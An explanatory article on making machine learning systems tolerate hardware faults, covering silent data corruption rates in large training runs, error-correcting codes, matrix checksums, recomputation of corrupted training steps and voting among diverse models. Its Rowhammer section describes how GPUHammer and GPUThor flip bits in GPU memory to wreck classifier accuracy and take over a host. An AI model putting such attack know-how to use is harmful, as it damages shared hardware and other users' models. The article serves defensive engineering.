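# Hardening machine learning systems: redundancy, input checks, fail-safe design and selective protection

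## What can go wrong, and what hardening means

Hardening a machine learning system means adding parts, checks and fallbacks so that it keeps working, or at least fails harmlessly, when its hardware makes errors, its inputs are bad or someone attacks it. The main techniques are redundancy (spare copies or spare bits), input checks, a safe way of stopping or handing over control, and selective hardening, which protects only the components where errors would do most harm. Engineers worked out much of this for conventional computers decades ago, but neural networks add another difficulty. A network multiplies its inputs by millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by a person. A wrong weight looks like any other number, so the program usually keeps running with it.

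### From fault to failure

The field's basic terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong value inside the system, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside.

Suppose a car's computer looks for pedestrians in camera images. A stray neutron, produced when a cosmic ray hit the upper atmosphere, strikes a memory cell that holds one bit of a weight. This strike is the fault. It changes the bit from 0 to 1, which is called a bit flip, and the weight goes from 0.5 to 32,768. The wrong weight is the error, and it does no harm until the computer reads it. When the next camera frame arrives, the network multiplies the weight by, say, 0.2 and adds 6,553.6 to a sum instead of 0.1. If that sum feeds the score for "empty road", that score far exceeds the score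 for "pedestrian". The detector then misses the pedestrian, which is the failure, and the car does not brake.

An error can disappear at any step before it reaches the output. The computer may reload its weights before it reads the bad one. Or the wrong product may lead to a negative sum, which a common step called ReLU replaces with zero. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) gathers results from fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting values in a system to see what happens. Across about a dozen image networks, only about 0.1% to 1.6% of the injected errors changed the output, but those errors can be dangerous. In the paper's opening example, a network labels a truck as a bird after one soft error, a temporary fault that leaves the hardware undamaged.

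When one system is part of another, a failure of the inner system is a fault in the outer one, and can cause it to fail in turn. If the car's detector fails but a radar triggers the brakes in time, the car as a whole has not failed.

The consequences of a hardware fault also depend on whether anything raises an alarm. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A fault can be benign, leaving the output unaffected. The hardware can correct the error, or detect it but be unable to repair it. The fault can also cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result and raises no alarm, as in the case of the pedestrian.

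### Why the position of a bit matters

The harm from a bit flip depends heavily on which bit flips. The common 16-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent (a power of two) and ten for a fraction, and it stores the exponent with 15 added. So 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the leading bit of that exponent makes it 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, a difference too small to matter to a network.

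The leading exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, and most weights in a trained network are well below that. Flipping the bit to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, though a weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result). For numbers of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero, which the network tolerates much better. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits corrupted the output more often than flips from 1 to 0.

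Many small devices store weights as 8-bit integers, in which the leading bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the leading bit turns it into −125. That is a large error, but no single flip can change an 8-bit integer by more than 128. A flip can change a value more in a format that covers a wider range of numbers. When Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats, flips corrupted outputs 260 times as often in the one with 21 bits for range and 10 for precision as in the one with 5 for range and 26 for precision.

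Flipping a single bit in the worst position illustrates the problem, but defective chips often produce other errors. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI computation. About half of the corrupted values came out as zero. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had exactly one wrong bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. An experiment that flips one random bit at a time is therefore a better model of a particle strike than of a worn-out GPU.

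### Four sources of trouble

The struck memory cell is a transient random hardware fault, which can be fixed by rewriting the cell. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace permanent hardware faults to defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in use, and slow wear. Many of these faults cause errors only occasionally, at a particular temperature or voltage or with particular data, even though the defect is always there.

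A network can also fail on perfect hardware because of a flaw it learned in training. If the training images showed hardly any people in wheelchairs, the detector may overlook them, and every car that uses it will have the same flaw. A related problem is out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as snow at night for a detector built for sunny streets. The boundary between the two problems is blurry, but the designers of the second detector never promised that it would work in snow.

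Attackers can also cause failures, either by making an adversarial input, which is designed to produce a wrong output, or by tampering with the hardware. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of heating memory chips with a hairdryer until the resulting errors break the software's security.

A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Three computers that run the same network and vote on the output will override an error from a struck memory cell in one of them, but all three will share any blind spot the network has learned. Retraining on better images removes the blind spot, but the chip remains just as likely to corrupt the weights. A filter that rejects snowy night scenes won't prevent errors when a defective chip processes a clear daytime image. A check that stops nearly every accidental error may not stop any deliberate ones, because an attacker who knows the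 check can search for errors that get past it.

### How often hardware corrupts results

Most of the recent evidence comes from data centres and points to defective chips rather than particle strikes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest language model on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. Tung and colleagues quote this figure as a share of GPU interruptions, but it is a share of all unexpected interruptions, including those caused by software bugs and network cables. The six cases make up a little over 2% of the GPU interruptions alone.

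Another much-quoted figure, a corruption "every week or two", comes from Google's *Gemini* (2023). Google's engineers expected this rate based on the scale of the training and published no count alongside it, though people often repeat the figure as an observation. In the first release, Google also blamed cosmic rays for machine failures, but it later removed the phrase without explanation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini TPUs multiple data centers and risks of cosmic rays*.

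Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a better count in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detector inside training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six cases amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta probably missed a larger share of incidents because its list could include only corruption that stopped the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. All 18 came from permanent faults, and the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as the company took the faulty GPUs out of service.

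Even this is a lower bound, because any published rate leaves out the corruption that nobody caught. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today sums up the problem as "how to measure the silence?" Meta (2025) reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft-error bit flips. It gives no time span for either number, so they are mainly useful for comparison.

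Silent corruption is rare compared with ordinary breakdowns, and most of the work it causes is in finding the source. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten training runs at ByteDance that started from the same saved state. In six of them, the training loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, suddenly jumped at a different step each time, while other runs finished without a problem. A software bug would tend to cause jumps at the same step, and the engineers eventually traced these to a defective GPU. Testing new hardware once is not enough to prevent this. Of the cases the researchers tracked, a quarter appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared only after about a year of use.

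At its strictest level, the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 requires the main chip to have fewer than ten soft-error failures per billion hours of operation. A million cars each driven an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so the limit allows fewer than four such failures a year across the fleet. Li and colleagues estimated that the unprotected neural-network accelerators of the time had failure rates above what the standards suggest.

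### What a protection can do

A protection can mask an error, detect it, or help the system recover from it. Masking delivers the correct result despite the error. Triple modular redundancy, the classic example, runs three copies and takes the majority result. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking also hides the loss of redundant parts. If one copy fails, the outputs still look correct, but the next fault will not be masked. Practical designs therefore combine masking with detection, which may only raise an alarm.

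Recovery brings the system back to a state without the error, often by returning to an earlier one. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) watch for suspicious updates to a language model during training and recompute the latest step when they see one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Recovery takes less work when the error is detected early. On Google's earlier large runs, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), engineers could need many hours to find a machine that was corrupting data, and then had to rerun a large number of possibly corrupted steps.

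Recomputing can correct a wrong result, but it doesn't repair the chip that produced it. Lei and colleagues ran one small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. A retry on that GPU would nearly always succeed, so the GPU would stay in service and could corrupt later computations.

Coverage is the share of harmful errors that a protection detects or corrects. If 1,000 harmful errors occur and coverage is 90%, 100 get through. A coverage figure means little unless one knows which errors were counted. Many training programs stop when they meet an infinity or a NaN, but in simulations by Tung and colleagues, those made up only 1% of corrupted values. The share of incidents that such a check catches may be higher, because one incident can corrupt many values. Error-correcting codes are extra stored bits that let memory find and repair a limited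 number of flipped bits. They don't protect against a multiplier that computes the wrong product, and they can also miss errors in memory. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the error correction should have caught.

Hardware diagnostics have the same weakness. The vendor's tests, which take hours, found two of eight faulty machines, while the ByteDance detector found all eight. This comparison understates how well the vendor's tests work, because ByteDance had already screened out the machines that fail such tests.

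Overhead is the extra compute, memory, energy or time a protection requires. Running everything twice and comparing the results detects errors but takes about double the resources, and correcting errors by majority vote takes about triple. ByteDance's detector slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of the matrix multiplications, which reduced its coverage.

The calculation for spare parts also assumes that they fail independently. Suppose each of two computers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If the computers also share a power supply that fails on one trip in ten thousand, the chance of losing both is about a hundred times higher. A failure like this, where one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail together, is called a common-cause failure. A flaw that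 every copy of a network learned from the same data is also a common cause of failure.

### Edge devices

Overhead matters most on edge devices, which are computers near the point of use, such as sensors, drones and car controllers, with tight limits on power, memory and compute. A microcontroller, the small chip inside a sensor or household appliance, typically has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and draws well under a watt. An embedded GPU of the kind used in robots has roughly 8 to 64 gigabytes and draws about 10 to 60 watts. The H100, the data-centre GPU Meta used to train Llama 3, has 80 gigabytes (Data Center Dynamics, *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*) and can draw 700 watts. Newer data-centre chips have more memory and draw more power.

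A microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory can hold a 300-kilobyte network, but not three copies of it. Phones have more memory, but language models need a lot of it. The larger of Google's two Nano models for phones, described in *Gemini*, has 3.25 billion four-bit weights, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes, so three copies would need nearly five. Running a single copy three times in a row saves memory but takes three times as long. A car camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, so a detector that needs 20 milliseconds per frame can run only once before the next frame arrives.

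## Redundancy against hardware faults: copies, codes and checksums

The simplest protection against a faulty computer is another computer that does the same work. Suppose two copies of the pedestrian detector process the same camera frame, and one reports a person while the other reports an empty road. At least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which, so the car has to brake or process the frame again. With three copies, the car can usually carry on, because a voter, a small circuit or program that compares the results, takes the answer that at least two copies share.

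### What three copies gain

Suppose each copy gives the right result with probability r, and the copies fail independently. All three are right with probability r³. Exactly two are right with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. The vote succeeds in both cases, so its reliability is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

For r = 0.99 this gives 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997, so the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. For r = 0.4 it gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than a single copy. The break-even point is r = 0.5. Below that, a majority vote is less reliable than a single copy because each copy is wrong more often than it is right.

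Parts can become more likely to fail than to work as they age. Suppose three copies each fail at a constant rate, last 10,000 hours on average and are never repaired. After 100 hours, each copy still works with probability 0.99, and the vote succeeds with probability 0.9997. After about 6,900 hours, each copy is as likely to have failed as to be working, and the three-copy system is no more reliable than a single copy. The system's average life is about 8,300 hours, which is shorter than that of one copy. Three copies without repair therefore suit a short mission. A system that has to run for years also needs a way to detect and replace a copy that is repeatedly outvoted.

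The formula slightly overstates the risk of failure with copies, because it counts any two wrong results as a failure. A network that picks one of a thousand labels may produce two different wrong labels on two broken machines. The voter then finds no majority and can at least raise an alarm.

The formula 3r² − 2r³, where r is the probability that each of the three copies works, overestimates reliability because it assumes the voter never fails. If the voter works with probability v, the whole system works with probability v(3r² − 2r³). With r = 0.99 and v = 0.99, that comes to 0.9897, slightly worse than one copy with no voter. At this value of r, the voter's reliability must exceed about 0.9903 for the system to be more reliable than a single copy. This is usually easy to achieve, because a voter is far simpler than the machines it compares. Some designs, including the guidance computer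 of the Saturn rockets, triple the voter too.

The voter also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Computers round after each addition of fractional numbers, so two healthy GPUs that add the same numbers in different orders can get results that differ in the last digits. A voter that compares every bit would raise false alarms. The designer can force all copies to add in the same order, allow a small difference, or compare only the final labels. Comparing labels takes little computation, but it misses errors that have not yet changed a label.

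### Copies in space, repetition in time

The copies can run on separate hardware, or one machine can do the same work several times. Repetition needs no extra chips and detects transient faults well, because they have usually gone by the second run. It can miss permanent faults, because a defective multiplier may give the same wrong product each time.

Many real defects are less consistent than that. The faulty GPU at ByteDance went wrong in one run out of 50, so repeating a faulty run would almost always give a different result, and comparing the two would catch most of its errors. Doing the second run on another GPU, or on different circuits of the same GPU, also covers defects that are always active.

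To save memory, a designer might store one copy of the network's weights and have three processors read it. If one of those weights changes from 0.5 to 32,768, all three processors compute the same wrong answer, so voting doesn't detect the error. Repeating the computation fails in the same way, because every run reads the same bad weight.

Corruption in the shared weights is a common-cause failure, like the failure of a shared power supply. If each processor errs with probability 0.01 and the shared weights are corrupt with probability 0.001, the system fails with a probability of about 0.0013, compared with 0.0003 if the weights are never corrupt.

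Giving each processor its own copy of the weights solves this but takes three times the memory. Designers can save memory by copying only the computation and protecting the stored weights another way, such as with an error-correcting code. For flaws learned in training, they use differently built models.

### How error-correcting memory works

An error-correcting code adds check bits whose values depend on the data, so that a flipped bit leaves a pattern of mismatches that reveals its position. Richard Hamming published the classic version in 1950. In its smallest useful form, four data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 in a row of seven, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The memory sets each check bit so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of ones:

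| Check bit | Positions that must contain an even number of ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If bit 5 flips, the counts for checks 1 and 4 become odd, while the count for check 2 stays even. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the flipped bit, so the memory flips that bit back. This works for every position because each one belongs to the checks whose numbers add up to it.

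This scheme fails when two bits flip. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, and their sum points to bit 3, which did not flip. The usual remedy is to add an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even. A single flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but still make some of the checks fail, so the memory reports an error instead of attempting a repair. Engineers call this single-error correction and double-error detection.

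The code cannot handle three flips. If bits 1, 3 and 5 flip, the total is odd, just as it is after a single flip, and all three checks fail. The positions of those checks (1, 2 and 4) add up to 7, so the memory flips bit 7, which was correct. This leaves four bits wrong and raises no alarm.

Adding four check bits to four data bits doubles the storage needed, but the number of check bits grows slowly with the size of the block, and eight are enough for 64 data bits. The approach depends on flips being rare and scattered, so that two seldom land in the same block before the memory has repaired the first.

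### When flips stop being rare

An attack called Rowhammer can break that premise. Reading one row of memory cells many times in quick succession disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, which flips some of their bits. Researchers have known of the effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with error correction switched off. They obtained only eight flips in the four memory banks (sections of the memory) they tested.

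Flipping only the leading exponent bit of one 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points, in the worst case from about 80% to 0.1%. The attacker needed only to run a program on a card shared with another customer.

All eight flips were single-bit errors, which error correction repairs, so Lin and colleagues advised owners to switch it on. They reported that it takes up 6.25% of this card's memory and reduces its speed by up to 10%. Nvidia gave the same advice, saying in a July 2025 notice that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

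*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a stronger attack. On four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction off, it flipped between about 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. It produced 387 double flips within 16-byte blocks, the block size that Nvidia's error-correcting code appears to protect. The code can detect double flips but not repair them. The attack also produced two triple flips of a type that the code silently changes to a wrong value.

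The number of double flips is close to what chance would produce. On the most vulnerable card, an average bank had about 23,600 flips among 4.2 million blocks. If flips fall at random, the expected number of blocks with two flips is 23,600² ÷ (2 × 4.2 million), or about 66. The researchers found an average of 77. Double flips were no longer rare because there were many more flips overall, and the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips. A thousand times as many flips therefore produce about a million times as many double flips. At GPUHammer's rate, the same calculation gives about two double flips per million gigabytes, which explains why error correction seemed to be a complete defense in 2025.

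The team could test only the A6000 with error correction on, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. The A6000 produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one error that was repaired wrongly without any warning. The uncorrectable errors came about once an hour on average, and each stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The Hacker News reports a rate of one every two hours, based on a day's test of a single bank. Lin and colleagues estimate that, at the hourly rate, an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

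The paper's most serious result is a full takeover of the host computer with error correction on. It describes this only on the A6000, on a machine that the attacker did not share with other users, and after about four days of preparation. Two press accounts contradict the paper and each other. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that an ordinary program gained full control on all four cards with error correction on. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), written for the security company Kaspersky, says that the researchers did not manage to run code of their choice at all.

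Most of the opportunities for this takeover came from errors the card had detected. The card kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an uncorrectable error, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data. Detection protects a system only if the system stops before anything uses the corrupted data.

According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, a new notice from Nvidia now advises owners to keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence. Nvidia also recommends hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach, and expects this to block or substantially limit the takeover. "Limit" is more accurate, because Lin and colleagues found that isolation closes the route through detected errors, for which 26 of the 94 were suitable, but not the route through the silent wrong repair.

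Administrators can also watch for bursts of corrected errors, which may indicate an attack, and avoid sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other. A lasting solution needs new hardware. Stronger codes can repair several flips in a block, though they take more memory and bandwidth, and newer memory counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

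CyberInsider (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the attack produced no flips on certain cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory. Data-centre chips for training large models also use HBM-family memory. The original premise still holds for accidental flips, because no one is deliberately multiplying them, so error correction remains worthwhile against them.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

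Codes protect numbers in storage. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described a similar way to protect arithmetic. It suits neural networks because most of their computation is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The method predicts the sum of each column of the product without computing the product itself, so a mismatch between the predicted sums and those of the computed product reveals an error.

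Let the inputs be A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the weights W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The product is

AW = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Its column sums are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. To predict them, add up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6], and multiply this single row by W:

[4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72].

Now suppose a bit flip turns the 43 into 59. The first column adds up to 78 instead of 62, and the check fails.

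A similar check on the rows lets us repair the error. The row sums of W are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives the expected row sums of the product, 41 and 93. The second row now adds up to 109, which is 16 too high, and the first column is also 16 too high. The error must be in the entry where that row and column cross, and subtracting 16 from it restores the correct value of 43.

The check adds little computation when the matrices are large. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and predicting the column sums takes another million, or 0.1%, plus some additions. With fewer input rows, the check adds proportionally more work. When a language model generates one word for one user, A may have a single row, and predicting the column sums then means repeating the whole multiplication. The row check avoids this because the weights don't change while the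 model is in use, so the system can add up their rows in advance.

Adding up the rows of W in advance also makes it possible to detect the corrupted weight that the three copies missed. A check can detect a bad value only if part of the check does not depend on that value. Suppose the 5 in W becomes 21 in memory before the multiplication starts. The product is now [[35, 22], [91, 50]], with column sums of 126 and 72. The column check passes because its prediction uses the same corrupted W and also gives [126, 72]. The row check fails because the row sums of W computed before the corruption predict 41 and 93, while the rows of the product add up to 57 and 141.

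With whole numbers the two sides must match exactly, but rounding means that fractional results rarely do, so the designer has to choose a threshold for how far apart they can be. Many AI chips use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.25 between 32 and 64. A fault-free chip might therefore get 61.75 where the prediction was 62. A threshold of 1 would allow that difference and still catch the change from 43 to 59, but it would miss a flip that turned 43 into 43.25.

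Errors that small seldom matter. But rounding differences accumulate in a long sum, so the threshold for a column of thousands of numbers has to be looser, and larger errors can go undetected. Keeping the checksums in a more precise format than the data reduces this problem.

### Checking an attention layer

Attention layers, which let a language model relate each word to the others, are harder to check. For each word, the layer compares a "query" with the "keys" of all the words to produce scores. A step called softmax turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to one, which the layer uses to average the words' "values" (rows of numbers). Ordinary checksums can cover the multiplications before and after softmax separately, but they can't be carried through softmax, because it doesn't preserve sums the way multiplication does.

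*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) replaces the separate checks with a single one at the end. Suppose two words have the values [1, 3] and [5, 7], and the proportions are 0.25 and 0.75. The output is [4, 6], which sums to 10. The rows of values sum to 4 and 12, and averaging these sums with the same proportions also gives 0.25×4 + 0.75×12 = 10. The chip can carry the row sums as an extra column of values, so the check needs little additional hardware.

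This equality holds for any proportions, including wrong ones. If a corrupted score changed them to 0.5 and 0.5, the output would be [3, 5] and both sides would still equal 8. The check therefore misses any error that affects both calculations equally, just as the column check missed the corrupted weight.

To test the design, Titopoulos and colleagues simulated a chip and flipped one random bit in each run, with a threshold of one in a million. The check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of the faults, depending on layer size, and missed 0.3% to 0.5%. The remaining 0.6% to 2.7% were false alarms. These were rarer in larger layers, where the checking circuit makes up a smaller share of the chip. The checker added at most 5.3% to the chip's area and 1.9% to its computing energy, excluding memory.

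Checksums have had less encouraging results on defective hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues describe an earlier study of language-model training on faulty machines from a production data centre, where matrix checksums mostly failed to detect the corruption. The defects seemed to lie outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Checks on matrix multiplications did expose faulty machines at ByteDance, so the outcome depends on which part of the chip is broken. Even a perfect matrix check covers only the matrix multiplications, which take 43% to 97% of a language model's running time, depending on the workload. Some designs put checksums on only selected layers to save computation.

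### Recomputing a corrupted training step

In many training runs, every GPU holds the same weights and processes different text, but these copies give little protection. Before each update, the GPUs average their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. One corrupted gradient therefore causes every copy to make the same wrong update, and comparing the copies afterwards would show no difference.

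Altenbernd and colleagues therefore look for the damage in the updates. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while small language models trained on a single GPU. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, usually faded. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did more lasting harm. Limiting the size of the gradients, as many training programs do, prevented some, but not all, of the worst outcomes. When a corrupted gradient reached infinity, the limiter scaled all the gradients to zero, so the training data for that step had no effect.

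The detector measures how much the size of the weight updates changes from one step to the next. It raises an alarm when this change is too large compared with the average from early in training, and it is more sensitive when the gradients have also grown suddenly. With the recommended setting, the alarm threshold is 20 times the average change when the gradient size rises by 1, and twice the average when it rises by 100. An infinite or invalid gradient always triggers the alarm. After any alarm, the program discards the step and computes it again from the same data.

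The team injected faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, at places where earlier tests had shown the strongest effects. After 10,000 steps they measured the loss, for which lower is better:

| Model size (weights) | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation | Seconds per step, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 0.98, 0.99 |
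| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.93, 3.95 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 11.61, 11.68 |

The faults wasted about a third of the training, although the differences in loss look small. The unprotected models finished with a loss that a healthy run had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Recomputation recovered all of the wasted training and took about 1% more time. Recovery might be harder in practice, because the researchers switched the fault off while the program repeated a step.

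A detector that flags only unusual updates can miss damage that builds up through normal-looking ones. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted each part of a language model in turn and found that the largest disturbance during training often differed from the damage left at the end. Errors in the values or in the layers after attention made the loss jump, but training largely corrected them. Errors in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first but left the most lasting damage of any errors in the forward pass, because they changed which words the model attended to while it was learning.

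The system therefore protects different parts of the network in different ways. For the queries and keys, it uses repetition in time: the GPU computes them twice and compares 128-bit summaries of the two results. For the rest of the forward pass, the system measures how much the signal grows in a few layers and compares each GPU's value with the median of the others. If either check fails, the system repeats the step.

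The program protects the gradients without copying them. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of the leading bits of their exponents are zeros, and flipping one of these to 1 makes the gradient much larger. The program multiplies all gradients by 32,768 before the backward pass and divides them by the same factor before it updates the weights. Between these two steps, a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient, which does little harm, than to enlarge it.

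Xia and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2-1B, which have 0.6 and 1.2 billion weights, injecting 813 faults per run.

Unprotected training failed completely when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the loss of a fault-free run. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, unprotected training still worked, but its loss was about 0.02 too high, and the protection removed almost all of that difference. The protection slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model.

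Against the smaller faults, scaling the gradients removed at least 95% of the excess loss when used alone, while computing queries and keys twice removed less than a tenth of it. No single measure was enough against the larger faults. The comparison between GPUs also detects small errors poorly. In a separate test, it caught 17 of 48 ten-number faults on the Llama model and 7 of 48 on the Qwen model, though it raised only one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

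Altenbernd and colleagues' detector performed less well in the same experiments. It slowed training by 11% to 12%, compared with the roughly 1% its inventors measured, and more than half of the excess loss from the ten-number faults remained. Xia and colleagues ran this rival method in their own setup, so their implementation may explain the difference in speed. The missed faults are easier to explain, because an error in ten numbers may never produce an unusual update.

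Full duplication is also starting to need less overhead. SpareTrain, a 2026 method from Xia and colleagues, duplicates the whole training computation but avoids part of the usual overhead. Many training programs already compute parts of the forward pass twice, because this takes less memory than storing every intermediate result. SpareTrain uses the second computation as a check and runs other repeated work when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

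Both sets of fault-injection experiments assume that the fault is absent when the step runs again. That is true of a particle strike and usually of an intermittent defect. A defect that always corrupts the same operation can make both computations of the queries and keys give the same wrong result, or spoil every retry. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector can run on each GPU before the gradients are averaged, which shows which GPU raised the alarm. The operator can then repeat the step on a different GPU and remove the first one if its alarms recur.

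## Different models voting: diversity and shared mistakes

Moving a computation to another GPU removes hardware errors, but not the flaws that every copy of a network learned in training. Designers deal with those flaws by building versions that differ. Algirdas Avižienis and a colleague proposed this for ordinary software in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote.

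*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining different kinds of model, such as a neural network and a set of hand-written rules, or training the same kind of network on different data. The versions can also use different sensors, since glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar. A simple fallback that takes over from a complex model is another form of diversity.

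### What a vote needs

The case for voting depends on each model usually being right, the models making errors independently, and the voting rule turning mostly correct answers into a correct decision. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Suppose that heavy fog makes all three models fail together on 5% of inputs. If each model's total error rate is still 10%, each must fail on about 5.3% of the other inputs. The vote fails on every foggy input and, by the same formula, on about 0.8% of the others. Its error rate is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058, or 5.8%, about twice the rate for independent models.

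Adding more models hardly helps when they share the fog problem. A vote among nine models would fail on only 0.09% of inputs if their errors were independent, but with the shared problem it fails on 5.0%.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that versions can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, even if their developers never communicate and nothing like fog affects them all. Suppose a newly written version has a 55% chance of failing on each of the hardest 10% of inputs, and a 5% chance on each of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10%, as before. Two versions fail together on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. In general, the chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure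 rate across inputs, here 0.01 + 0.0225.

A vote among three such versions fails on 6.4% of inputs. On the hard inputs it does slightly worse than a single version, because each version is right less than half the time there. A vote among 101 versions is wrong on about 8% of all inputs, and with still more versions the rate approaches 10%, the share of hard inputs. Even if each version is right on most inputs overall, voting helps only on inputs where each version is right more often than not.

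Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended this analysis to versions built by different methods. How often these versions fail together depends on whether the same inputs are hard for each method. Fog is hard for a camera but easy for a radar, so pairing them can lead to fewer joint failures than using two cameras.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. On a million further tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

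*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

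This comparison understates how alike the programs were. One poor program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected if failures were independent. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, about three coincidences would be expected, but there were 419. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. In 81 of those 121 pairs, the programs were written in different languages.

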